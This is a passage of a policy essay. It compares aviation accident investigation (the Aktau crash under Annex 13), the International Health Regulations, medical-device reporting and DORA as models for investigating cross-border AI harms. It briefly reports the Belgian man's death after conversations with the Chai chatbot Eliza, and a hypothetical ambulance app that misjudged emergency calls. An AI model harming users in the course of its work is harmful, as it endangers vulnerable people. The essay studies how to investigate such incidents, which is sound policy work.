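Michigan Public reported that Russia's aviation authority had first pointed to a bird strike. Kazakhstan published its preliminary report on 4 February 2025, 41 days after the crash, though the recommended limit for accidents that attract great public attention is 30 days. AZERTAC's *Brief of the preliminary report of the investigation*, a summary by the Azerbaijani government, lists two noises from outside the aircraft, 24 seconds apart, over Grozny. All three hydraulic systems failed within about half a minute of the first noise. The investigators found foreign objects in the damaged fuselage and no evidence of a bird strike.

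President Putin had already apologised to Azerbaijan and acknowledged that Russian air defences were active at the time, but had not accepted responsibility, according to Fortune's *Putin apologizes to Azerbaijan and admits Russian air defense was working* (2024).

On the first anniversary of the crash, Kazakhstan issued a progress statement instead of a final report. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (2025) reports that metal fragments from outside had probably damaged the aircraft. The investigators thought the fragments might resemble parts of a warhead but could not establish where they came from. They were arranging with American authorities to have a burnt memory card examined at its manufacturer. No final report appears to have come out by December 2026.

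The procedure worked well at first. Within weeks, investigators from several countries had examined the same evidence and published facts that contradicted one government's early explanation. But although Russia took part, the countries did not agree on who had fired what.

It also matters which country leads the investigation. If the aircraft had come down near Grozny, Russia would have led an investigation into its own air defences. Iran was in that position after its forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran took three days to admit shooting it down, and experts in France did not read the recorders until July. An AI version of these rules would have the same weakness, because a government would lead the investigation if its own AI system injured foreigners on its territory.

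### Why the investigators don't assign blame

Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Identifying a cause does not assign blame, and any proceedings about blame must be separate. Kazakh police are therefore conducting their own criminal investigation into the Aktau crash.

States must withhold witness statements and cockpit recordings from courts and the public unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the damage to future investigations. The rule exists because pilots and engineers may stop speaking openly if their words can be used against them.

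Russia and Azerbaijan settled compensation themselves. In April 2026, a *Joint Statement* (2026) by their foreign ministries attributed the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* reports that Azerbaijan dropped its demand for Russia to punish those responsible. The no-blame rule had let both governments take part in one investigation while arguing elsewhere, but it gave the victims' families no ruling on responsibility.

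AI incidents mostly go to authorities that both investigate and punish. The Belgian data protection authority, for example, can fine the company it is questioning. Companies would have less reason to withhold information from a separate investigator with no power to fine them. Regulators and courts could still act against those companies, using evidence they had gathered themselves.

### The Chai case under aviation's rules

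If similar rules had covered AI in 2023, Belgium and the United States would have had these duties after the death of the Belgian man who talked to the chatbot Eliza.

| Aviation role | Chai case | What the country would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Belgium | Notify the United States, investigate, and publish a report, if possible within a year |
| State of the operator | United States, for Chai | Send information about the app and state whether it would join the investigation |
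| State of design | United States, for EleutherAI's GPT-J and Chai's changes to it | Send information about the model |
| State of manufacture | United States, for Chai, which assembled the finished app | Send information about how the parts fitted together |
| State of registry | None | Nothing, because AI systems have no equivalent register |

Under aviation's rules, Belgium would have had to start investigating at once. Its authorities actually opened an investigation fifteen months after the complaint. An American representative could have brought advisers from Chai and EleutherAI, who could have explained whether EleutherAI ever received users' conversations. The Belgian complainants had no way to check this. Belgium could also have recommended changes to how the app responded to suicidal users. The United States would have had to reply within 90 days, though it could have refused to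 act.

If Chai had still been in Cambridge, the United Kingdom would have been the state of the operator and the state of manufacture, and the United States would have been the state of design for GPT-J. All three countries would have known their roles without first deciding which company was liable.

However, Annex 13's definition of "accident" excludes self-inflicted injuries, so it would have to change to cover the Belgian man's death. The duties also fall on governments, which are required to share only the information available to them. The American government probably had no records of Eliza's conversations and had no AI accident investigator to obtain them. Each country would need a body with the legal power to demand such records from companies.

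### Events that spread

Aviation's rules are written for accidents that happen in one place. But a faulty AI model can injure people in ten countries in the same week, and each country would then be a state of occurrence with its own investigation. Public health's approach suits this problem better.

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, each government names a national focal point, an office that WHO can contact at any time. Britain's is the UK Health Security Agency, which assesses events with health authorities in the affected part of the country, according to its *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. The regulations, as published by the Council of the European Union, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency.

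Even one case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza requires notification. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread internationally?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

Two positive answers are enough. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea of an automatic list for the AI incidents that their flowchart escalates immediately.

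Governments must also report certain risks they discover outside their territory, such as when an infected traveller arrives from abroad. An equivalent rule for AI would help the victim's country most. If American officials learned that an ambulance app built on an American model had misjudged emergency calls in Kenya, they would have to report it even though nobody in the United States was hurt.

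The health system's main weakness is that WHO depends on governments to report events promptly and can't enter a country to check without its consent. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. The time limit for notifying WHO also starts only once officials have assessed an event, so a slow assessment can delay the warning without breaching the limit.

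In 2024, the World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations, in part to require each country to have an authority that coordinates its work under the regulations. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, list among the main shortcomings of the 2005 version its lack of "deep prevention", which means stopping outbreaks at their source, for example by preventing a virus from spreading from animals to people. Incident reporting for AI has a similar limit, because it does not stop a company from releasing a badly tested model.

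### Medical devices and banks

Medical-device regulators have a narrower arrangement that may suit AI products well. Through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, they exchange confidential reports about serious problems with devices sold in several countries. They can share a concern before the manufacturer has recalled anything. Regulators could share warnings about AI apps in a similar way, but only with those that join the exchange and accept its confidentiality rules. If Kenya had not joined, its regulator might still have to wait for a public warning.

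The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to report major computer incidents. Gomez and colleagues list several of its thresholds:

- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected;
- disruption for more than 24 hours;
- an effect in at least two member states;
- costs above 100,000 euros.

Under DORA, an incident normally has to affect a critical service and pass at least two thresholds, so spreading to a second country is not enough on its own. A company can check these thresholds quickly, but the geographical one counts only EU member states, so a failure that affected customers in France and Kenya would not meet it.

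Under DORA, a bank must also treat smaller incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent cause and together meet the test for a major incident. This rule would cover a chatbot that repeatedly gave one company's customers the same harmful advice, but not the same fault in ten companies' apps. DORA partly addresses this by having national authorities pass reports to European supervisors, who alert other member states where relevant and could notice that several banks had trouble with the same supplier.

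### Identifying the system and its users

The aircraft that crashed near Aktau had a registration, 4K-AZ65, that identified it and its owner. But a chatbot's users often can't tell which model it runs on, and its operator can change the model quickly. The public register proposed at the Athens Roundtable would partly solve this problem.

Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has also covered remotely piloted aircraft, but only if the aircraft is certified or its operator is authorised. Such an aircraft could crash in one country while its pilot is in another, much as a chatbot can injure someone far from the company that runs it. Investigators can examine the pilot's control station and the data link as well as the wreckage. An AI agreement could also start with systems that already need official approval or registration.

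The number of deployers is a harder problem, because a popular model may run inside thousands of products, while an airliner has one operator at a time. Aviation's practice of notifying the state of design would help, because it lets one government see that the same part has failed in different airlines' aircraft. ICAO's member states called for such notifications in 1962 so that manufacturers' countries would learn of possible defects. No government could fully investigate every harmful chatbot answer, but authorities could fully investigate deaths and serious injuries and group smaller incidents by cause.

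Open-weight models complicate this further. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. The local company is relatively easy to hold responsible, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. Aviation's rules would let the United States take part in an investigation without settling that liability first. The developer could explain how it tested the model, even if it had no record of the chatbot's conversations.

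### Secrets and refusals

Aircraft manufacturers have trade secrets too. Annex 13 gives their advisers access under a government representative's supervision and forbids them to reveal the investigation's findings without permission. AI companies could accept similar terms. The greater difficulty is that companies abroad usually hold a chatbot's conversation logs, safety settings and test results, whereas Kazakhstan had the wreckage and could decide where to send the flight recorders. A duty to preserve logs after a serious incident would ensure there is a record similar to a flight recorder's. It would require strict privacy rules, because people tell companion chatbots things they would not tell anyone else.

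Governments may also refuse to cooperate. The Chicago Convention lets them depart from much of Annex 13 if they notify ICAO, but not from a few basic duties after fatal or serious accidents, including holding an inquiry and sharing its findings with the state of registry. Governments accept these rules partly because foreign airlines need permission to fly into a country, and because almost any country may need another's help after a crash. A chatbot can reach users without their government's permission, and only a few countries have leading AI developers. The United States would therefore have to supply far more information than most of its partners, and it has been wary of such commitments elsewhere, rejecting the 2024 amendments to the health regulations in July 2025.

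Tran argues that rivalry between states makes lasting cooperation on AI harm difficult. American developers would still benefit from taking part, because early reports from abroad would help them fix faults before a government blocked their products. Americans can also be the victims, as they could have been with the talking bear from Singapore. Governments could start by naming contact points and promptly notifying each other of deaths, which would put little burden on developer countries and would not require them to hand over a company's secrets.
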